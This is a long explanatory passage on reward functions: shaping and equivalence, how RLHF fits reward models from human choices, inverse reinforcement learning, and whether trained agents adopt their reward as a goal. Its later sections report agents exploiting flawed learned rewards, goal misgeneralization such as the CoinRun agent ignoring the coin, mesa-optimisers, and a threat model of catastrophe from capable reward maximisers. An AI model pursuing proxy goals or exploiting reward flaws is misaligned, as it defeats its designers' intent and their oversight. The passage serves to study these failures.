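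Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible results without changing their average. Suppose the customer's door sticks, so that moving forward from s₁ gets the robot through only half the time. The original rewards are 1 for getting through and 0 for failing, which average 0.5. Rewards of −2 for getting through and 3 for failing have the same average. The robot now earns more when it fails, but it can't make failure more likely, so both sets of rewards rank policies the same way.

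A weaker standard is to preserve only the optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that this allows many more changes. The designer can choose a new value ψ(s) for each state. The new reward R must then make the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) equal to ψ(s) for every action that was optimal in s, and lower than ψ(s) for every other action. In the corridor with a door that doesn't stick, if ψ is 0 in every state, both forward steps must earn 0, but the other steps can have any negative rewards.

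For example, the reward for waiting could be −0.01 in s₀ and −100 in s₁. Going straight to the door is still best, but the ranking of other policies changes. Under the original rewards, a robot that waits once in s₁ earns 0.81 and one that waits twice in s₀ earns 0.73. Under the new rewards, the first earns −90 and the second about −0.02. The ranking matters when training doesn't find the optimal policy.

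Some standards are stricter than preserving the ranking of policies. The Markov reward theorem left only the scale of the rewards arbitrary, because it started from preferences over all finite histories, including unfinished ones. Shaping can change those preferences. Under the original rewards, one step forward from s₀ and one wait there both earn 0. After shaping with the potentials 0.9 and 1, the step still earns 0 but the wait earns −0.09.

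Shaping can change even preferences over complete runs if the runs start in different states. An owner who can put the robot down in either s₀ or s₁ should choose s₁ under the original rewards, because the best return is 1 instead of 0.9. After shaping, the best return is 0 from both, so she should be indifferent. This matters to the owner but not to the robot, which doesn't choose where it starts. Shaping preserves her preferences over lotteries of complete runs only if the potential is the same in every possible starting state. Every return then shifts by the same constant, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows.

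| What must stay the same | Permitted changes to the rewards |
|---|---|
| Preferences over lotteries of all finite histories | Positive scaling |
| Preferences over lotteries of complete runs | Positive scaling, shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and any change to steps that no run can reach |
| Ranking of all policies | Positive scaling, any potential-based shaping, and redistribution |
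| Optimal policies | Any rewards that keep the same actions optimal |

### When the environment changes

The last two standards in the table apply only to a single environment. The robot's original and redistributed rewards, for example, are equivalent only while the door sticks. If someone oils the door so that it always opens, the robot still earns 1 for going through with the original rewards. With the redistributed rewards it earns −2, so it should wait in the corridor instead.

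Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever a change in the environment alters the probabilities of an action's results, a reward function that was equivalent to the original before the change can give that action any expected reward after it. A reward function can also assign any number to an impossible step, such as going directly from s₀ to the door, and that number starts to matter if a builder adds a shortcut. These results apply only when the reward depends on where a step leads, because redistribution can't change a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

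Potential-based shaping is more robust because the potentials cancel wherever the actions lead, but it depends on the discount factor. With potentials of −10 and γ = 0.9, the robot earned 1 for each step before the door and 11 for reaching it. If γ rises to 0.99 and the rewards stay the same, going to the door earns 1 + 0.99 × 11 = 11.89, while waiting forever earns 100.

### Measuring the difference between reward functions

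Comparing the numbers directly is a poor way to tell whether two reward functions express similar goals. Suppose one function gives a robot 0.001 for reaching a door and another gives it −0.001, with 0 for everything else. The numbers are almost equal, but the robot should go to the door under the first function and stay away under the second. Rewards of 1 and 1,000 are much further apart, yet the robot should go to the door under either one.

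Skalse and Abate therefore standardise reward functions before comparing them. One way is to pick any policy π and replace the reward for each action with the average of

R(s, a, s′) − Vπ(s) + γVπ(s′),

where Vπ is the value of each state under π and the rewards R. This removes the effects of shaping and redistribution. For example, let π be the policy of always waiting. Under the shaped rewards in the first table, its values are −0.9 in s₀ and −1 in s₁. The standardised reward for reaching the door is then 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, and for every other step it is 0, so the original rewards reappear.

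Dividing all the rewards by a measure of their overall size then removes differences of scale. The distance between the two rescaled functions is small if and only if choosing policies by one function can never lose much reward as measured by the other. The rewards of 1 and 1,000 now have a distance of 0, and those of 0.001 and −0.001 are as far apart as possible.

### Reward as notation

Abel and Ho compare reward functions to sentences. An active sentence and its passive version differ in syntax, or form, but have the same semantics, or meaning. In their view, the meaning of a reward function is the preference between policies that it expresses, and a reward of 7 is notation with no meaning on its own. In this analogy, potential-based shaping resembles rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

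This analogy fits the corridor well, but it leaves somewhat unclear which preference is the meaning. Abel and Ho describe the meaning mainly as a ranking of policies, but when they discuss shaping they identify it with optimal behaviour. The rewards that penalised waiting by 0.01 and 100 have the same meaning as the original if meaning is optimal behaviour, but not if it is the ranking of policies. The ranking is the better choice for an agent that has not yet found the optimal policy.

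Combining goals raises a harder problem. Abel and Ho consider it a basic property of goals that they can be combined, as in running a marathon while avoiding injury. Suppose s₀ has a charger, and the owner adds a reward of 0.2 for each step that the robot waits there. Waiting forever in s₀ is then worth 2 and going to the door is worth 0.9, so the robot waits. If she first multiplies the original rewards by 10, going to the door is worth 9, so the robot goes. Rescaling either part doesn't change what it expresses alone, but it can change what the sum expresses, as when adding two people's utilities.

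Scale can matter for a single reward function too, if the agent chooses partly at random. Suppose the robot's odds of moving forward instead of waiting are e¹⁰ᵈ to 1, where d is the return it would lose by waiting once. In s₀, d is 0.09, so it moves forward 71% of the time. If all the rewards were ten times as large, it would move forward 99.99% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping and redistribution leave this kind of policy unchanged, while scaling generally does not.

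### Equivalent rewards and learning speed

Reward functions with the same meaning can also differ in how quickly an agent learns from them. Under the original rewards, a robot that has never reached the door has received only zeros, so it has no reason to prefer moving to waiting. Under the shaped rewards, it receives −0.09 the first time it waits. It also doesn't need to plan ahead, because the action with the highest immediate reward is always the best one. But to choose these potentials, the designer must know the best return from every state, which means having already solved the problem, so in practice designers use estimates.

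Ng and colleagues tested such estimates on a grid where the agent had to reach the opposite corner. Each step gave a reward of −1, and the agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. As Klassen explains, they estimated the value of a position as the negative of its distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Agents learned faster with this estimate as the potential than without shaping, and using half the estimate also helped.

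Abel and Ho expect equivalent notations to have different practical advantages, so differences in learning speed are consistent with their view. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, 2014) describes a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora that helps explain these differences. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each state. Wiewiora's result is that an agent with shaped rewards learns in the same way as one that keeps the original rewards but starts its estimates at the potentials. The two agents' tables always differ by Φ(s) in state s, so they rank the actions there identically. The potentials therefore act as an initial guess about the environment, and the penalty of 0.1 for waiting in s₁ need not mean that the owner dislikes waiting there.

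More flexible kinds of shaping can lose this guarantee. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method from 2015 for converting any Markov reward into a potential that depends on the state, action and time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy and proposed gradually reducing the extra rewards during training instead.

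*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with standard kinds of shaping. The main advantage of potential-based shaping was that learning depended much less on the scale of the added rewards.

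## What does a reward model learned from human choices represent?

So far the delivery robot's owner has written the rewards herself, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write them. For example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a poem about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can say which poem she likes better, even though neither is correct or incorrect and it is hard to imagine a formula that would score them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers collect many such choices, fit a reward model to them and train a system to earn high rewards from that model.

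### How the fitting works

A chatbot's reward model is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Engineers connect these numbers to people's choices with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that an annotator chooses the first one is

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

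*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard fitting method. The loss for each choice is −log σ(d), where d is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss. For example, the loss is 0.31 when d is 1 and 1.31 when d is −1.

The choices determine only differences in reward, because adding a constant c to both rewards multiplies every term in the fraction by exp(c), which cancels. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts, and a poem with a reward of 5 need not be better than a recipe with a reward of 3. This is harmless for a chatbot, which only has to choose between responses to the same prompt, but it can matter for a robot. If annotators compare only clips of equal length, a constant added to the reward for every step also cancels, yet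 it can determine whether the robot should go to the door or wait in the corridor forever.

Under the formula, the odds of choosing the first response are exp(r₁ − r₂) to 1, so the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 73% of annotators choose the first response, the odds are 73/27 = 2.7, and the difference is about 1. A 60% majority gives a difference of 0.4, and a 95% majority gives 2.9.

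### What the size of the numbers means

Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, these rewards don't have an arbitrary unit. Doubling a reward difference from 1 to 2 would raise the predicted majority from 73% to 88%. The unit comes from the noise in people's choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that the difference in quality an annotator perceives is the difference in reward plus a random error that follows a bell-shaped distribution called the logistic. The size of a reward difference is therefore meaningful only relative to the typical error.

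Differences between the reward model's scores therefore measure how reliably people choose one response over another, not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 99% of annotators choose an essay over the same essay with a spelling mistake, which gives a difference of 4.6. Only 60% choose a sound medical answer over one with a dangerous error that is hard to spot, which gives a difference of 0.4. The annotators may still care far more about the medical answer.

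RLHF treats these numbers as if they were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, because it trains the system to maximise expected reward. Suppose 73% of annotators choose response A over B and 95% choose B over C, giving A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and −2.9. A chatbot that always gives B has an expected reward of 0, higher than the roughly −1 for one that gives A or C with equal probability. But no annotator compared B with a gamble between A and C. The spacing of these rewards comes from the rate of disagreement or error, whereas the spacing of the owner's utilities came from her answers about lotteries.

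Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, also fit rewards on the assumption that choices contain no noise, which they consider a good alternative when a language model does the labelling. Under this assumption, each choice shows only that one total reward is higher than another. Many reward functions can satisfy all these inequalities, and an arbitrary limit on the weights sets the scale.

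Unanimous choices are a problem for the Bradley–Terry formula. If everyone chooses A over B, the loss keeps falling as the difference in reward grows, so the best difference is infinite. Small changes near unanimity also have large effects. Raising a majority from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to the difference as raising it from 50% to 91%. Small samples make unanimity more common, and with only one annotator per pair, every choice is unanimous. Engineers can add a penalty on large rewards, but the penalty then partly determines how large the difference is.

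The same problem affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on the choices without a separate reward model. In DPO, the reward of a response is β log(p/p₀), where p is the trained chatbot's probability of giving that response, p₀ is the original chatbot's probability, and β is a number meant to limit how far the two drift apart. If the choices are unanimous, DPO's loss keeps falling as the probability of the rejected response goes to zero, whatever β is. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues showed DPO overfitting in a small synthetic experiment. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the loss with (d − ½)², where d is again the difference between the two rewards. The best d is 0.1 if 60% of annotators choose A and 0.5 if all of them do, so it stays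 finite even when the choices are unanimous.

Treating a fitted reward as what people want requires three more assumptions:

- The annotators share one scale of reward.
- They judge a clip of behaviour by the rewards in it.
- Their choices reveal their goals, apart from random mistakes.

### When annotators disagree

Suppose 60% of annotators value response A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If each annotator always chooses the response she values more, 60% choose A, and the fitted reward for A is 0.4 higher than for B. But the mean value of A is 0.6 and the mean value of B is 0.94. The reward model favours A because a large group slightly prefers it, although a smaller group strongly prefers B. (Taking a mean assumes that the two groups' values are comparable, which preferences alone can't establish.)

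More careful annotators can make this problem worse. If each person's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula with these values, the first group would choose A 52% of the time and the second group 27%. Overall, 42% of choices would favour A, so B would get the higher reward. Mistakes are evidence of strength of preference here, because people make more of them when they care less, but only if the formula describes how each person errs.

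*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave this information out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

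They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted rewards rank the options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over another option. The ranking of A and B can therefore depend on which other options are in the data. Suppose we add a response C, which the first group ranks below B and the second group ranks between B and A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its Borda count is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its Borda count is 70%. B now gets the higher reward, by about 0.3, and the model predicts that 58% of annotators would choose B over A, even though 60% still choose A.

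If the first group pretends to like C better than B, B's average falls to 40% and A comes out on top again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

The fitted rewards do rank options by mean value if hidden context affects every option like independent random noise with the same, not too unusual, distribution. Otherwise, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. For instance, if the second group in the 60–40 example valued B at 0.1 instead of 1, its choices between A and B would be the same, but B's mean value would be 0.58 and A would have the higher mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't claim that the mean is always the better standard, because it can give a few people with extreme preferences too much influence.

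Pairwise comparisons can also hide how annotators' preferences differ. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, although half the annotators now rank B first and none did before. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify such a mix of preferences, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three responses. Even one annotator's choices can reflect a mix of preferences because, as Lambert notes, people's preferences may shift while they label a long series of examples.

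Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a case of hidden context on data from the AI company Anthropic. In half of the response pairs, annotators had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one, but the reward model was given no information about which standard applied. The researchers then gave the model pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful, and counted how often the harmful response got the higher reward.

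| Reward model and training data | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, using a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The proposed remedy, a distributional model, gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single number, and the range is wide when people's judgements conflict. The cautious score is the 1st percentile of this range, so a response that is very good by one standard and very bad by the other scores poorly. Using this score roughly halved the jailbreak rate compared with the standard model trained on both kinds of data. The method detects a conflict without identifying its cause, but caution is only one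 way to resolve it. For the Pell Grant chatbot, a cautious score might still favour leaving the information out.

### How people judge a clip

When engineers train robots or game-playing programs, annotators usually compare short clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that they judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards in the clip. But people also consider where the behaviour is leading. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of two clips from a chess game. Someone who cares only about winning will prefer the clip that ends in the stronger position, even though both clips have a partial return of zero because neither side has won yet.

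Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much expected return the agent lost by not acting optimally. Marklund and Van Roy propose that people judge it by its bootstrapped return, which adds the return the person expects after the clip ends. The robot's corridor shows how the models differ, with the original reward of 1 for reaching the door and a discount factor of 0.9.

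| Clip of one step | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| From s₁ through the door | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| From s₀ to s₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Waiting in s₁ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Waiting in s₀ | 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

An owner who judges by partial return is indifferent between the last three clips. One who judges by regret prefers the step from s₀ to s₁ over waiting in s₁, because the robot made no mistake in taking the step. One who judges by bootstrapped return is indifferent between these two clips, because both end in s₁.

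Regret and bootstrapped return both depend on the person's beliefs, which can be wrong. In another example from Marklund and Van Roy, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure. She believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, so she prefers clips in which it moves left. In fact the left edge is a dead end. If the robot has a correct map and interprets her choices by regret, it will infer that she attaches a large reward to being at the left edge, when she prefers those clips only because she is mistaken about the map.

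The bootstrapped-return model fits two functions to a person's choices, one for her rewards and one for the future return she expects from each state. The second function can then account for her mistaken beliefs, so that the rewards are still correct. Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people on a grid of 25 squares. Both wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but only one believed that it could pass through walls. The method recovered the shared reward function from either person's choices, reaching an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons of short clips. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place, because the expected future return then cancels out.

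The simulated people chose according to the bootstrapped-return formula, so the experiment shows that the method works if people follow the formula, but not that real people do. The method is fairly safe even if they don't. If people actually judge by partial return, the fitted expectations can be zero. By contrast, fitting partial returns to choices that depend on expectations generally gives the wrong rewards. There is some evidence of this in practice. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues fitted partial returns to people's choices and found that the learned rewards partly reflected rewards still to come.

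### Means treated as ends

Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which might cook her more vegetables when she would rather have a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that mistaking a means for an end in this way can do serious damage.

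They prove that if people judge by bootstrapped return, but engineers fit partial returns to choices between single steps from the same state, the fitted reward for a state is its value (the total return expected from it, relative to the average) plus a constant. The robot then gets a reward for every step it spends in a promising state. Potential-based shaping avoids this by also subtracting the value of the state the robot leaves.

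Their example has three states. An ordinary state has a reward of 0, a stepping stone has −1 and a goal has a large reward M. From the ordinary state, an agent that tries to move reaches the stepping stone with a small probability ε. From the stepping stone, it can stay or move to the goal, and the goal always leads back to the ordinary state. If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move spends about 98% of its time in the ordinary state and earns an average of 0.97 per step.

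Now suppose the reward model gives the stepping stone 1 instead of −1, an error of only 2 points on a scale that runs to 100. Under this model, always moving earns 0.99 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 1. The best policy under the model is therefore to reach the stepping stone and stay there, which actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by treating the fitted reward as a mixture of the true reward and the value. With these numbers, the agent gets stuck if value makes up just over 2% of the mixture. They prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, the agent still gets stuck when M is large enough and ε small enough. The danger arises because the agent can't return to the goal often and can stay as long as it likes in a state that is promising but not rewarding in itself.

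Similar behaviour has occurred in video games. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained with learned rewards on *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stopped at the top of the ladder and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth under a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value, and their theorem covers only the three-state example. An engineer who notices an agent stuck on a ladder can correct its rewards, though the agent may then get stuck at another intermediate step.

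If people judge by regret instead, the same fitting method gives lower rewards to actions that lose more return. In the corridor, the learned rewards are the shaped rewards from the previous section, which preserve the optimal policy. But Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in several tasks when the learned rewards only approximated regret.

### Can behaviour reveal a goal?

Inverse reinforcement learning works from a person's actions rather than her comparisons, and it faces a more basic form of the problem with beliefs. Someone who loses nearly every game of chess may be trying to win but playing badly, or she may be a good player who wants to lose.

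Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so the policy by itself rules out no goal. Three explanations always fit:

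- The person has no goal. Her reward is always 0, and her planner produces the same policy whatever the reward.
- She is perfectly rational. Her reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner maximises it.
- She is perfectly irrational. Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner minimises it.

More observation doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every state. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A program that describes any explanation can also compute the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the three explanations above,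 so none of the three is ever much longer than the shortest explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little length, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

They also argue that the explanation we would consider correct is more complex than these three, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. In one study, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of their goals would have to include how much of each price was due to this effect. The claim that the correct explanation is more complex is a conjecture, and the whole result assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any explanation could be the shortest.

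The proposed remedy is to add assumptions about people's goals or planning that can't be inferred from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A common one is that people are rational apart from random noise, but under this assumption a person who repeatedly makes the same mistake will seem to want its result. Other researchers model particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and infer them together with the goal. Another approach starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the data. People usually agree about when someone has made a mistake, so they must already share many normative assumptions, and a system might be able to use their judgements.

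RLHF also relies on such an assumption. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an annotator is more likely to choose the response she values more. If she were more likely to choose the one she values less, the rewards inferred from the same data would all be reversed. The assumption is plausible when she compares two poems, but less so when she compares two long proofs and one contains an error she can't find. In Marklund and Van Roy's model, she can be wrong about what happens next, but she is still assumed to evaluate a clip correctly given what she believes.

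### Optimising a learned reward

A reward model that agrees with people on most ordinary examples can still be a poor guide when a powerful system searches for the behaviour with the highest reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study this case theoretically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer gives an agent a fixed reward function that depends only on outcomes and approximates her true one. The agent knows its environment and finds the policy that maximises the reward function it was given.

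Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others. One knows nothing about the environment or the designer's goals, so it achieves little, good or bad, like an untrained robot that falls over. The other knows the environment but maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's goals. If nearly all possible outcomes are much worse than the present state of the world, the second agent does far more harm, because it can reach extreme outcomes and its reward function does not favour good ones. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the results of these two agents.

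They conclude that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will produce a catastrophe unless the reward function contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. A reward model can only get this information from the choice data, so the data set would have to be enormous. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and can still give good results.

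This doesn't show that current systems are close to such a point, and most known cases of agents exploiting a flawed reward have been benign, according to the paper. The result also depends on the reward function staying fixed. In practice, engineers often collect new human choices about the trained system's behaviour and refit the reward model, which can correct errors left by the first data set. This helps only if people see the bad behaviour and recognise it as bad before it does serious damage.

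### Alternatives to a single reward

Some methods drop the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that one number per response can explain people's choices. Suppose 60% of annotators choose A over B, 60% choose B over C and 60% choose C over A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same reward, so a chatbot that always gives A scores as highly as one that gives any mix of the three, even though most annotators choose C over A.

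*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes an alternative by Munos and colleagues, Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two players. Each player picks a policy, and a player wins if people choose its response over the other's. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the cycle of A, B and C, this policy gives each response with equal probability. An online version of IPO is equivalent to one of the algorithms for finding such a policy.

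Nash learning doesn't require transitive choices, but it still needs the probability that people choose one response over another, averaged over all annotators. In the example where 60% slightly preferred A and 40% strongly preferred B, it always gives A. Adding C doesn't change this, because a majority still prefers A to each of the others. But like the Borda count, the method doesn't account for strength of preference.

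Annotators may also be unable to choose, for example between a fast drive and a safe one. Engineers often discard such answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let annotators label two clips as incomparable, which is a separate answer from equally good. Their method fits a separate reward for each objective, much as a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. Under this method, annotators are likely to answer "incomparable" when one clip is much better for one objective and much worse for another.

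This approach drops the completeness axiom, but the designer has to know in advance how many objectives there are. Drago and colleagues also prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats clear conflicts as incomparable can have a convex loss, the bowl-like shape that makes the best fit easy to find in the standard case. After the model is fitted, someone still has to choose between policies that each do better on some objectives and worse on others.

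## Does training on a reward make that reward the agent's goal?

Even if a reward function represents someone's preferences exactly, a system trained on it may end up with different preferences, because of how the reward changes the system during training.

### What a reward does in an update

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a junction where it can turn left or right. Its policy has an adjustable number for each turn, θ₁ for left and θ₂ for right, and it turns left with probability exp(θ₁)/(exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂)). Both numbers start at 0, so each turn has a probability of 0.50. After each run, a training program changes the numbers by the policy-gradient rule:

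θ ← θ + αG ∇log π(a | s)

Here a is the turn the robot took, G is the return that followed, and α is the learning rate, which scales the change. The last term, the gradient, is the rate at which the log probability of that turn changes with each number.

Suppose the robot turns left, the return is 1 and the learning rate is 1. The gradient is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 for θ₁ and −0.50 for θ₂, so θ₁ becomes 0.50 and θ₂ becomes −0.50. The probability of turning left is now exp(0.5)/(exp(0.5) + exp(−0.5)) = 0.73. A return of 0 would have changed nothing, and a return of −1 would have lowered the probability to 0.27.

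This calculation uses the return only to weight the update. The policy doesn't have to store, predict or observe it. If the owner ended training here and disconnected the sensor that measures rewards, the robot would still turn left 73% of the time.

A single update doesn't compare the options either. Suppose turning left gives a return of 1 and turning right gives 2. A robot that happens to turn left becomes more likely to turn left again, although right is better. The comparison appears only when the updates are averaged. At the start, when both turns are equally likely, a left turn raises θ₁ − θ₂ by 1 and a right turn lowers it by 2. The average change is therefore −0.5, and over many runs the robot will tend to learn to turn right. Each update strengthens whatever produced the action, but on average the updates move the policy towards higher returns. Much of the dispute about trained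 agents' goals depends on these two facts.

### Optimised for a goal, or pursuing one

Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) distinguishes being optimised for something from optimising for it. A bottle cap is highly optimised for its purpose, but it doesn't pursue anything. Evolution selected humans for replication. People pursue related things, such as starting a family, but few care about replication itself. Mikulik points out that if people did, donating sperm and eggs would be much more common.

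In his main example, engineers train an agent on mazes and reward it for reaching the exit, which is always a red door. They then stop the training and put the agent in mazes with blue exits and red objects elsewhere. The agent might go to the exits, walk into walls, or skilfully find its way to the red objects. "Go to the exit" and "go to red things" earned the same rewards in every training maze, so the rewards can't have favoured one over the other. Which goal the agent learns depends on something else, such as which feature is easier for the network to detect.

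The update rule shows that the reward function need not be the policy's objective, but it doesn't show that it can't be. Mikulik also argues for the stronger claim, on the grounds that training uses the reward only between actions and nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. But a person can save money for great-grandchildren she will never meet, and a policy could likewise represent a reward that it never observes.

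Mikulik's essay is an informal introduction to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the learning algorithm the base optimiser. If the network it produces also runs an optimisation algorithm, they call that network a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one it was trained on. Mikulik uses "mesa-optimiser" more loosely, for any trained system that is goal-directed, and concedes that nobody has a good way to find out such a system's goal. Researchers can infer it from behaviour, but they then face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that any behaviour fits many goals. Mikulik prefers to look for the mechanism inside the network.

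### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced failures like the one Mikulik had imagined. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

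An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, so its success rate needs a baseline. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent had learned instead. Their training method has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the return. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and they didn't change noticeably when a coin was visible. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times that it reached it, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to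 move right, while the critic had learned to assign a high value to the place by the wall. Even a system this small may not have a single learned goal.

The agent missed the coin far less often when training was more varied, even if the coin was in a random place in only 2% of the levels. But sometimes the reward doesn't determine which goal is right. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in training had determined whether colour or shape mattered.

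An agent can also learn to pursue something that never earned a reward. In one game, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which required a key, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Its reward function was correct, unlike the one in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example.

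Calling these failures of goals requires a way to distinguish them from failures of skill. Langosco and colleagues compared the probability of an agent's path under two hypotheses, one that the agent is heading for some square on a grid and the other that it follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. For paths to the wrong square, the method gave a probability above 99.9% that the agent was goal-directed. For paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorised route, it gave 7%. But the researchers had generated these paths from simple rules, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

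The agent that ran past the coin couldn't observe its reward, which may be why it did so. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose observations included its past rewards. It had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, with a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected one negative reward after another, whereas acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

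Langosco and colleagues designed their levels to make the reward and a substitute for it coincide, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. The sphere agent is better evidence on that point, because other researchers had built it for a different purpose. The coin agent is still a standard example. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention it at the start of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their study of language models.

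### Turner's three claims

The best-known argument against treating reward as the agent's goal is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). It makes three claims, which need different evidence:

- Reward is not the agent's goal by definition.
- Reward does not express how good an outcome is.
- Trained agents will not primarily value reward.

Turner quotes a standard textbook's description of reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This fairly describes what the training algorithm does on average, but the trained policy need not have the same aim. The coin agent is a counterexample, so Turner's claim about definitions holds.

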